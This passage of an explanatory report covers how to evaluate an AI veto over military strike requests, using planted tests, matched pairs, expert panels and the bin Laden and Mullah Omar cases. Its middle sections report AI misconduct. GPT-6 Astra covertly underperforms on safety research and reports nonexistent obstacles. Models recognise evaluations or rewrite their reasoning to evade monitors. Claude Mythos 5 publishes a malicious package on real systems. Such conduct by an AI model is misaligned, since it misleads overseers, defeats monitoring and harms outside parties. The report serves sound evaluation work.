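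The test becomes more useful in combination with the log. In the militia example, the veto blocked 200 of 1,000 requests, and investigators found 40 wrong strikes among the 800 it allowed. If R of the blocks were rightful, officers sent 960 − R sound requests and the veto blocked 200 − R of them. Suppose the veto blocks 10% of real sound requests, as it did in the test:

200 − R = 0.1 × (960 − R), so R ≈ 116

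This estimate replaces the log's range of 0 to 200, but it assumes that the planted sound requests were as hard to judge as real ones. If the veto blocks 5% of real sound requests, R is 160, and if it blocks 15%, R is 66.

The veto caught 95% of the planted wrong requests (95% confidence interval: about 89% to 98%), but the log's upper limit on its catch rate for real wrong requests is 83%. Either the examiners' planted requests were easier to catch than real ones, or the veto handled the planted ones differently.

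Planted requests are likely to be too easy, since people who invent a wrong request tend to make it plainly wrong. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should assess military AI under the conditions in which forces use it. For a veto, that means planting requests with old photographs, missing fields and mistaken database entries. Before planting a request with a mistake like the one behind the Minab strike, the examiner has to decide whether the veto should be able to detect that mistake, because otherwise the test has no agreed right answer.

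### Matched pairs

An examiner can check for favouritism by sending each request twice with one feature changed, such as the ally that asked for the strike. Social scientists study hiring discrimination the same way. They answer job advertisements with invented applications that differ only in a feature such as a name that suggests the applicant's ethnic group, and count the replies to each version.

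Suppose an examiner writes 100 requests and sends each one in Army A's name and again in Army B's:

| | B version blocked | B version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **A version blocked** | 30 | 2 |
| **A version allowed** | 12 | 56 |

The name made no difference in 86 pairs, so the evidence of favouritism comes from the other 14. The veto blocked only the Army B version in 12 of these and only the Army A version in 2. If the veto favoured neither army, each of the 14 results would be like a fair coin toss. Of the 16,384 equally likely sequences of 14 tosses, 106 have at least 12 heads and another 106 have at least 12 tails, so the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 212/16,384, or about 0.013. Overall, the veto blocked 42% of the B versions and 32% of the A versions, a gap of 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17.

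The two versions describe the same target on the same evidence, so this test, unlike those of the two armies' log, needs no known base rate. The examiner should still report results for the sound and wrong requests separately.

If the software has no randomness, even one pair with different decisions proves that the name changed a decision. The examiner can then use the 12-to-2 split to judge whether the effect generally runs against Army B. If the software has randomness, it may decide differently on two identical files, so the examiner should also send some exact duplicates to see how often that happens.

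The size of the gap depends on which requests the examiner chooses. A name is unlikely to change the decision on an obviously sound request, so a test full of obvious cases will show little effect. Using only borderline cases will exaggerate the effect on ordinary requests.

Matched pairs also detect only the effect of the feature that differs between them. Pairs that differ only in the army's name would miss a rule against requests without drone video, so the examiner would need another set that varied the video. Changing one feature can also imply a change in another. A name on a job application can suggest social class as well as ethnicity, and a request in Army B's name might look suspicious simply because it comes from a valley where Army B has no troops.

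### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose examiners plant 300 sound requests and the veto blocks none of them. If the veto wrongly blocked 1% of sound requests, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The examiners can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful blocks is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 planted requests with none blocked.

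A rate just below 1% could still mean about eight wrongful blocks among 850 sound requests a year. That wouldn't matter much if they were spread at random, but one or two could be enough to protect a militia leader. If that leader is the target of one request in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any request against him. Someone who deliberately built in this protection could also tie it to a date or a code word that ordinary requests never contain.

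Rather than run more tests of the same kind, examiners would do better to list the people and property that someone might want to protect, and plant several test requests against each. In the pipeline example, they could move the pipeline on the map and see whether the blocks move with it. This method works only for people and property that somebody has thought to list. If the veto consists of written rules, engineers can also read them all, but a large neural network has no such rules to read.

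### AI models and the school at Minab

A published test from November 2026 uses the Minab school itself. Vals, an AI evaluation firm in San Francisco, tested whether commercial AI models would help select military targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, its researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, used public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the military compound. The researchers asked models to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes, and sometimes limited them to three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline.

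IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%). That was double the rate of any other company's model, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, and OpenAI's three models never marked the school. Vals also found that reluctant models could become much more willing to mark targets when the researchers described a scene differently.

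For 22 of 32 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 84%. That range covers only one model's answers to repeated questions about one place. Estimating how often the model would mistake schools in general for military sites would take photographs of many schools. Minab will become less useful as a test because newer models may have learned about the strike in training.

A clean result is ambiguous, because a model can avoid marking the school either by recognising it or by declining to mark anything. In another part of the study, on computer-generated drone images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in only 6% of responses to ordinary instructions. Vals counted refusals as good results because it was studying safeguards against misuse. But a veto has to decide every request, and declining to look for targets doesn't show that a model can tell a school from a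 barracks.

The drone images showed an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, villages and ambulances. Jaff and Ozerov created the scenes, so they knew who was a civilian. In frames released with the study, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene. The headline percentages for these images count responses with at least one marked target, right or wrong, so they are not error rates.

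Anthropic called the results unacceptable. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, it also said that the study measures image recognition, not the model's competence in a real military operation. That limit is fair, since a fielded system would also have maps, databases and other intelligence. But a veto that relied on a model to identify buildings would still depend on image recognition, and its other sources could be as out of date as the database entry for Minab.

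### Effort that depends on the subject

An examiner who counts only blocks and approvals can miss favouritism shown through poor work. OpenAI reported an example in its own model on 4 November 2026. Its employees had noticed in August that GPT-6 Astra often stalled on AI safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of the model abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles.

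To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the engineers changed only the variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. They graded the results against a hidden list of items. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

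OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what accounted for the difference:

| Runs included | Gap between the versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the missing work therefore came from runs in which the model neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. Doubt seems to be involved, but the last row doesn't prove that it caused the drop, because removing runs with doubts probably removed more from the safety side than from the other and left the remaining runs unmatched. Instructing the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. It considers excessive caution the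 most likely explanation, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

A veto could favour Army A without blocking more of Army B's requests. It might require another photograph for Army B's requests, or take an hour to process them when Army A's take a minute. By the time it approves the strike, the target may have gone. Examiners should therefore record delays and demands for more information in every matched pair, along with the final decision.

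Small differences in how often a veto blocks each army also take many tests to detect. If it blocked 10% of one army's requests and 16% of the other's, examiners would need about 490 unmatched requests from each army for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer requests if they used matched pairs that differ only in the army's name. If the veto blocked only Army B's request in 7 of every 100 pairs and only Army A's in 1 of every 100, about 170 pairs would give the same chance.

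### Whether a veto can recognise a test

A planted request shows how the veto would treat a real one only if the veto treats both the same way. A program of fixed rules, like Arkin's ethical governor, will do so if the inputs are the same. A veto built on a large AI model might respond to signs that a request is artificial, such as a tidy file or a target that no sensor has reported before.

In 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research measured how often two OpenAI models explicitly reasoned about being evaluated, before and after training intended to reduce covert misbehaviour. The rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5% of samples for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3, so Apollo warned that some of the improvement in behaviour might come from the models recognising the tests. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation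 awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

If a veto can recognise planted requests, a clean test record may be almost worthless as evidence of how it treats real ones. Suppose it recognises nine in ten planted requests and always decides those correctly. Then only about 30 of 300 error-free tests are evidence of how it treats real requests, and the upper limit on its error rate rises from 1% to nearly 10%. If it recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit.

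Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

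Anthropic later showed each computer output from that run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its steps during the run. The model could recognise the evidence, but Anthropic concluded that the context and the model's own earlier actions had biased its interpretation.

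Anthropic also edited the record and restarted the model from the altered point. When the edits added stronger signs that the situation was real, at the step where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model did not publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

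These experiments make it harder to judge whether a veto has recognized a test, because a model's statements about whether a situation is real may not predict how it acts. An evaluator can't conclude that a veto treats planted and real requests alike just because its reasoning doesn't mention testing. A mention of testing also doesn't prove that the veto would have decided differently if it had taken the request as real.

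Anthropic faced the same uncertainty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a proper simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations.

Examiners can make planted requests harder to recognise by changing a single fact in a real request and sending it through the usual channels at the usual hours. To check for remaining clues, they can train a separate program to tell planted files from real ones. If it succeeds, the planted files contain a clue that the veto might also use. Even if it does no better than guessing, a more capable model might still find clues that it missed.

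### Reasons in the log

In a rule-based program like Arkin's governor, engineers can check the stated reason for a block by switching off the constraint the program named and running the request again. A veto built on a language model might cite a nearby school, but that explanation is also generated by the model and may leave out whatever caused the block.

In its first account of the incidents, in July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

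Asking the model for an explanation afterwards was not much more reliable. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 record at many points and inserted questions about whether the model's actions could cause real harm. 13% of the answers acknowledged that possibility, rising to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When an answer acknowledged some risk and Anthropic asked why the model was continuing, the next answer retracted the acknowledgment in 56% of cases. Officers who ask a veto system why it blocked a strike could similarly get an answer that depends on how they ask.

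Some newer models can also change their written reasoning on demand. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study, reported in March 2026, in which 13 models did this in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. These figures measure what Astra can do when told to, not how often it misleads anyone unprompted. Even so, Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

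Written reasons can also mislead software that checks them. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitors caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. A force that used one AI model to check another's reasons for blocking strikes could make the same mistake.

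Logged reasons are still useful because examiners can test them. Suppose the log lists a nearby school as the reason for 50 blocks. Engineers remove every sign of the school from those files, change nothing else, and submit them again. If the veto now allows 45, the school mattered to those decisions. In the other five, something else was enough to produce a block, perhaps a hospital that wasn't in the logged reason or the name of the army.

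Planted requests can also reveal a veto that gives right answers for a bad reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known program that was trained on a game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A veto trained on photographs of schools with painted playgrounds might similarly learn to block strikes near bright paint. Examiners can check for this by planting some requests to strike schools without painted playgrounds and others to strike brightly painted barracks.

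### Looking inside the model

Engineers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a file. Anthropic used two tools to do this when studying its incidents. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

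Both methods have serious limits, since the autoencoder can invent content and the template lens scores only single words. Anthropic treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations. For Mythos 5, they gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, despite their faults, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. OpenAI also wants auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning, and is investigating activation monitoring.

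These tools are currently better at suggesting what to test in a veto than at proving why it blocked a strike. Suppose they repeatedly indicated that the concept of Army B was active while the veto processed files from both armies about the same valley. Examiners would then have a reason to write matched pairs about that valley, but this would not prove favouritism, since the valley might simply be where Army B fights. A force can use the tools only if it has access to the model's internal computations, which a supplier may not provide unless the contract requires it.

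## Expert review of blocked requests and later observation of spared targets

Planted requests show how a veto handles cases that examiners invented. Judging whether it rightly blocked a particular real strike requires examining that request or its target. Experts can review the file again, or observers can keep watching the spared target. Neither method requires the force to carry out the strike.

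### What a panel of experts can establish

To set up a panel, the force draws a random sample of requests and removes from each one the veto's decision and any information that arrived after it. Several experienced officers separately judge whether a reasonable commander would have refused each strike. The sample should include allowed strikes, because otherwise the reviewers would know that the veto had blocked every request, and the labels for blocked and allowed strikes would come from different sources.

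Doctors have tried something similar on a large scale. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If recovery looks hopeless, doctors and relatives may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies without anyone learning whether they would have woken up. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients from one hospital registry and counted the outcomes of 1,431 as hidden. Most of these had died after the withdrawal of life support. The others had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, but the study included them because unrecorded decisions might have limited their treatment.

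Thirty-eight experts from several countries reviewed the cases, meeting by video in groups of three or four. They saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask a presenter to look things up in the patient's health record. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven answers that ranged from no chance to more likely than not. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours, or about 43 minutes per patient. At that rate, a force could review 200 blocked requests in about 144 expert-hours.

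The experts all put the chance of recovery at or below 1% for 36% of the patients, and all put it higher for 16%. They disagreed about the remaining 48%. The share of patients judged to have more than a 1% chance therefore ranged from 16%, if all the experts had to agree, to 64%, if one was enough. If a military panel split in the same proportions over 200 blocks, it would unanimously uphold 72, unanimously reject 32 and disagree about 96. Provided the unanimous verdicts were correct, between 72 and 168 blocks would be rightful, a range about half as wide as the log's range of 0 to 200.

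Some of the disagreement depended on the threshold Elmer and colleagues chose. With a threshold of 10% instead of 1%, the experts disagreed about only 13% of patients, partly because few of their estimates came near 10%. A force should therefore tell its reviewers the minimum probability of a strike being wrong at which a commander should refuse it. It should not rely on the reviewers' confidence to settle disputes, because the median expert was "very confident" whether or not the panel agreed, although confidence was somewhat lower overall in the disputed cases.

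The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made recovery seem less likely. Experts from the hospital that treated the patients also gave lower estimates than outsiders. This could reflect better knowledge of how the hospital worked, or the same pessimism that had led to the original decisions. A force could likewise compare reviewers from the unit that runs the veto with reviewers from elsewhere.

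Elmer and colleagues also checked the experts in two ways. They showed the same experts 34 of the cases again at least a year later, without saying that these were repeats. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, and hid the outcome. A review of strike requests could copy the second check by including allowed requests whose results ground teams had established, with each file cut off at the moment of decision.

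Such cases would let a force correct for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers judge 80% of the known wrong strikes to be wrong, along with 10% of the known sound ones. They then judge 90 of the 200 blocked strikes to be wrong. If R of the blocks were rightful:

0.8R + 0.1 × (200 − R) = 90, so R = 100

This assumes that reviewers judge blocked requests as accurately as allowed ones. If the wrong strikes among the blocked requests are harder to recognise, and reviewers identify only 60% of them, R rises to 140.

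### Scoring software against experts' guesses

Engineers may want to use the panel's verdicts to compare two vetoes or train a new one. In August 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues tested this approach in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Their version of the cardiac-arrest data had 2,497 patients. The outcomes of 1,068 were known, and 726 of these had recovered. Each of the other 1,429 had three to five expert estimates. The researchers trained models to predict recovery using information available early in treatment, such as age and heart rhythm, then scored the predictions separately for patients with known and unknown outcomes.

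| How the model was trained | Ranking score, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The ranking score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who recovered above one who did not. The three models score equally well on it. But the model trained only on known outcomes predicted a much higher chance of recovery for patients with hidden outcomes than the experts did. The model that agreed most closely with the experts predicted a low chance for nearly everyone, including many patients who had recovered. Its squared error is worse than the 0.25 that results from predicting 50% for everyone.

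Two vetoes could rank the allowed strikes equally well and disagree completely about the blocked ones. The panel's verdicts would reveal that disagreement but would not prove which veto was right. Shen and colleagues stress that the experts were guessing at outcomes nobody can observe, so a veto that agrees with them more is not necessarily more accurate.

Average agreement with experts can also be misleadingly easy to achieve. Shen and colleagues trained one model as if every patient with a hidden outcome had no chance of recovery. Its predictions differed from the experts' estimates by 14 points on average, while the same kind of model trained on those estimates differed by 16. The first model came so close because the experts thought most of these patients had very little chance of recovery. Similarly, if a panel upheld most of a veto's blocks, a program that assumed every block was right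 would agree with the panel on most of them. An evaluator should therefore check whether the software can distinguish the blocks the panel upheld from those it rejected.

### When experts share a mistake

Panels are expensive, so a force might prefer to learn from decisions that officers have already made. In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues tried treating experts' agreement as a label for calls to a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline, but they left the problem of shared misconceptions to later work. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues addressed that problem in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), using 46,544 calls to the same hotline.

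Only one worker had handled each call, so the researchers had to infer whether others would have agreed. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and calculated how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. If a prediction was confident and didn't depend on just one or a few workers, they assumed other workers would have agreed. They used the workers' decision as the label for those cases and the recorded outcome for the rest.

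The recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. A model trained on this alone tended to miss other at-risk children, including some whose families later received support services. Adding decisions the workers agreed on helped the model find more of these children, and it remained about as good at predicting removals. The researchers could confirm this only for calls that workers had chosen to investigate. For strikes, the method could capture reasons for refusal that a record of civilian deaths would leave out.

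The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, and there is no way to check this from the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by simulating 20 experts who decided which patients in real emergency-department records needed priority. A model trained only on recorded outcomes had a ranking score of 0.795. When half of the experts refused priority to every woman, the method still raised the score to 0.816, because the experts disagreed about women and the method ignored their decisions in those cases. When all 20 refused priority to every woman, the score fell to 0.602, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

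In that last case, the gap between the shares of women and men given priority also changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the less extreme cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating such a jump as a warning of possible bias, though it can't prove bias because one group may really need priority more often.

Reviewers on a military panel could share a mistake in the same way. If they all believe that a man digging beside a road at night is planting a bomb, they will all misjudge farmers who irrigate at night. Adding analysts with the same training might not have corrected the misreading of the Razzo family's home in Mosul.

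Suppose three reviewers are each right about 80% of requests. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and all three are wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. But if all their errors come from the same false database entries, all three are wrong in 20% of cases. Adding reviewers would not help, and their unanimity would make the wrong verdicts look reliable.

A panel that sees only what the veto's sensors and databases supplied can judge whether a block was reasonable given that file, but not whether the file was true. To measure how much this matters, a force could have a separate group review the same requests with access to other databases and people who know the area. Suppose the panel upholds 30 of 50 blocks. The better-informed group upholds ten blocks that the panel had judged wrongful and rejects two that it had judged rightful, for a total of 38 upheld.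 Those ten blocks would have looked wrongful only because the file was wrong or incomplete, as it was at Minab.

A force that suspects favouritism between two allied armies should also hide from reviewers which army sent each request. It should draw reviewers from both armies, and preferably from outside them too, since hiding the army's name won't remove a belief that everyone on the panel shares.

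### Following up a spared target

Observers can check the facts about a target without relying on the veto's file, but they can't show how a strike would have changed the war.

| Evidence | What it can settle | How quickly it decays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued watching | Who enters a building, or what people unload from a car | Minutes to hours for people and vehicles, often months for buildings | It seldom identifies people by name |
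| Capture and questioning | A person's identity and role | Identity lasts, but memories fade | Prisoners may lie |
| Ground inquiry | Who lived somewhere and what they used it for | Weeks to years, as residents move away | Witnesses have no explosion to fix the day in their memory |
| Enemy records | Membership, rank, pay and what a building stored | Years, if the records survive | They seldom show who was at a place at a given hour |

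The last weakness of ground inquiry is specific to blocked strikes. After an aircraft bombs a street, residents can often say who was there at the time. If the veto blocks the strike, they have no reason to remember who was there. An investigator who arrives six months later may still find out that a building was a clinic, but probably not whether fighters were standing beside it when the strike was blocked.

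When a strike is blocked, the force has to decide right then whether to follow the target, and it should choose by lottery. If commanders choose, they will probably pick targets from the blocks that angered them most, where they were surest the target was real. Drone crews may prefer isolated compounds because they are easier to watch than crowded streets. Either preference could make the followed targets unrepresentative of the rest.

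Even in a random sample, the force will lose track of some targets. Suppose it follows 40 of 200 blocked targets, finds that 18 blocks were rightful and 12 wrongful, and loses the other ten. The share of rightful blocks in the sample is between 45% and 70%, depending on the lost targets, and sampling error widens the range to about 29% to 83% for all 200. An evaluator who dropped the ten lost targets would report 60%, which would be too high if fighters were better at evading drones than families were.

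Observers also have to record what was true when the veto blocked the strike. A veto might block a strike on a missile launcher because children are playing beside it, and officers might strike the launcher an hour later, after the children have left. The later strike can be sound without making the earlier block wrong.

### Three strikes on bin Laden that officials called off

No armed force has published a follow-up of strikes that a machine blocked. The closest public evidence concerns strikes that humans called off. The best documented of these are three plans to kill Osama bin Laden with cruise missiles. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes them.

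On 20 December 1998, the CIA had intelligence that bin Laden would spend the night in part of the governor's residence in Kandahar. Gary Schroen, its lead officer in the field, urged his superiors to strike that night. General Anthony Zinni, the regional commander, predicted that a missile strike would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders, and he worried about a nearby mosque. An intelligence officer on the Joint Staff estimated half as many casualties and did not expect damage to the mosque. The president's senior advisers decided not to recommend the strike because they doubted the source and a few hours had passed since anyone had seen bin Laden.

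Later intelligence appeared to show that bin Laden had left his room before the missiles would have arrived. The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations knew this when he spoke to the 9/11 Commission, but he still called it "a shot we should have taken". Under the outcome standard, the strike would apparently have been wrong, because it would have missed its target and endangered everyone nearby. The deputy director was instead judging the decision by what officials knew at the time.

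In February 1999, the CIA traced bin Laden to a desert camp in southern Afghanistan, next to a larger one where visitors from the United Arab Emirates were hunting. He often visited the larger camp, and the main worry was that a strike might kill an Emirati prince. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the Commission that officials called off the strike because the intelligence was dubious. Schroen and the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit considered it very reliable, and Schroen still believed years later that the United States had lost a chance to kill bin Laden.

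An Emirati official had denied to Clarke that any senior figures were there. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 6*, later evidence confirmed that they had been. That evidence showed that the danger was real, but it did not show whether bin Laden would have been at the larger camp when the missiles landed. There was little time to find out. He had apparently moved on by 12 February. In March, Clarke called an Emirati official to express concern about possible links with bin Laden, and within a week the hunters had hurriedly dismantled the camp.

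For five days and nights in May 1999, CIA informants reported where bin Laden was in and around Kandahar. The Commission thought this was probably the best chance to hit him with cruise missiles before September 2001. A senior military officer told the Commission he knew of nobody at the Pentagon or the CIA who had considered the strike a bad gamble. CIA managers told their staff that the military doubted the intelligence and worried about bystanders. But the officer said the Pentagon had been willing to act, and that the decision depended on a report that George Tenet, the CIA's director, had put the chance that the intelligence was accurate at 50-50.

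Tenet remembered few details. He recalled a single uncorroborated source, while the Commission described detailed reports from several sources. He had apparently been out of town for the decisive meeting, and the deputy who took his place remembered presenting the intelligence as about as good as it could get. The Commission's account includes no later evidence that settles where bin Laden was.

These cases received far more attention than a typical blocked strike would. The 9/11 Commission's staff had documents and could interview nearly everyone involved. Even so, later evidence largely settled the outcome of only the December 1998 case, and officials continued to disagree about whether all three decisions had been right. They also disagreed about the reasons for the decisions. Tenet cited the risk to bystanders in every case, but Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told the Commission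 that officials had never declined a strike on good intelligence because of that risk. A machine veto's log would at least preserve the time of the decision and the information the software received.

### The failure to kill Mullah Omar

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the US air war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone watched a group that officers believed included Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. He survived. *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014) describes an Air Force crew flying the drone from the CIA's campus in Virginia. Officers in Saudi Arabia were also watching its video, but the accounts disagree about almost every other important detail.

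In an early version of the story, the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that the drone had found Omar's convoy. According to VOA, he reported that the military did not fire at once because the general in charge had received legal advice against it. *US missed chance to kill Omar* (Dawn, 2001) blamed the rules of engagement, while *CIA 'had the opportunity, but not the authority'* (Buncombe, 2001) blamed the limits of the CIA's powers. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld would not confirm the story and said it was practically impossible to know for certain who was on the ground.

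General David Deptula, who was in the command centre in Saudi Arabia, gave WKNO (2016) a different account. He said Omar and his aides had gone into some small mud-brick huts, and the United States decided against dropping a 1,000-pound bomb because it might kill innocent people. He said the CIA then surprised him and his superior by firing the drone's missile at an empty truck, and everyone came out of the building. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* reports that the Air Force general running the air war was about to threaten to halt the opening campaign unless he got control of the CIA's drone.

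Other sources doubt that the truck was empty or describe another target. The Dispatch's *How the U.S. Drone Warfare Program Evolved Over Two Decades* reports that the missile hit a vehicle outside the compound and killed several guards. MIT Technology Review's *After 20 years of drone strikes, it’s time to admit they’ve failed* (2021) describes two missiles fired at a group of men. The Intercept, summarising a book by the journalist Chris Woods, concludes that nobody is sure who ordered the strike, because the CIA, the Air Force, Central Command and the White House were giving conflicting orders.

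An evaluator would need to choose among these versions before deciding what to label. If lawyers stopped a clear shot at a convoy, the evaluator would have to judge whether their advice was sound. If commanders spared the huts because of the people inside, the evaluator would have to find out who those people were. If the CIA's missile ruined a better plan, the failure was poor coordination.

### How fame decides which blocks get examined

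Investigators returned to the bin Laden decisions because he went on to organise attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people. If he had died in obscurity in 2000, probably nobody would have asked whether officials were right to spare the governor's residence. What a target does later also affects how people judge the decision to spare him. Berger warned against such hindsight when discussing a raid to capture bin Laden that the CIA cancelled in May 1998. He compared officials at the time to a driver looking ahead through a muddy windshield. The CIA had estimated the raid's chance of success at 30% or 40%.

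Rightful blocks produce no comparable inquiries. *A Brief History of Drones* (2012) recounts a US strike in February 2002 on three people in Afghanistan, one of them a "tall man". Officials soon acknowledged that he was not bin Laden and that they did not know who he was, but they maintained that the target had been appropriate. If a veto had blocked that strike, the log would have recorded the escape of a tall man who might have been bin Laden. Critics could have cited the block for years as a missed chance, with nobody able to identify the three people it had saved.

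Suppose a veto blocks 200 strikes, 110 rightly and 90 wrongly. Ten of the spared targets later take part in notorious attacks, and nine of those ten blocks were wrongful. An inquiry that examines only these ten will find that the veto was wrong 90% of the time, although it was wrong 45% of the time overall. The inquiry will miss 109 rightful blocks and 81 wrongful ones because their targets took no part in notorious attacks.

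Mistaken strikes also attract attention, which can make officials more cautious. In May 1999, the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence. The Commission thought this might help explain why officials held back in Kandahar soon afterward. A force could similarly react to a scandal by tightening its veto, and the resulting wrongful blocks would go unnoticed unless one of the spared targets became notorious.

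Random selection keeps a force from reviewing only the famous blocks, but knowing what a target did later can still bias the reviewers. The panel should therefore give its verdicts before anyone learns what the target did next. Schroen and the head of the bin Laden unit wrote down their objections soon after the December 1998 decision, so the attacks of 2001 could not have influenced them. Officers could likewise record how sure they are of a target's identity on the day the veto blocks their request. If they write "80%" on 50 randomly chosen requests and observers later confirm the identity in only 25, the force will know to discount their complaints about the veto.
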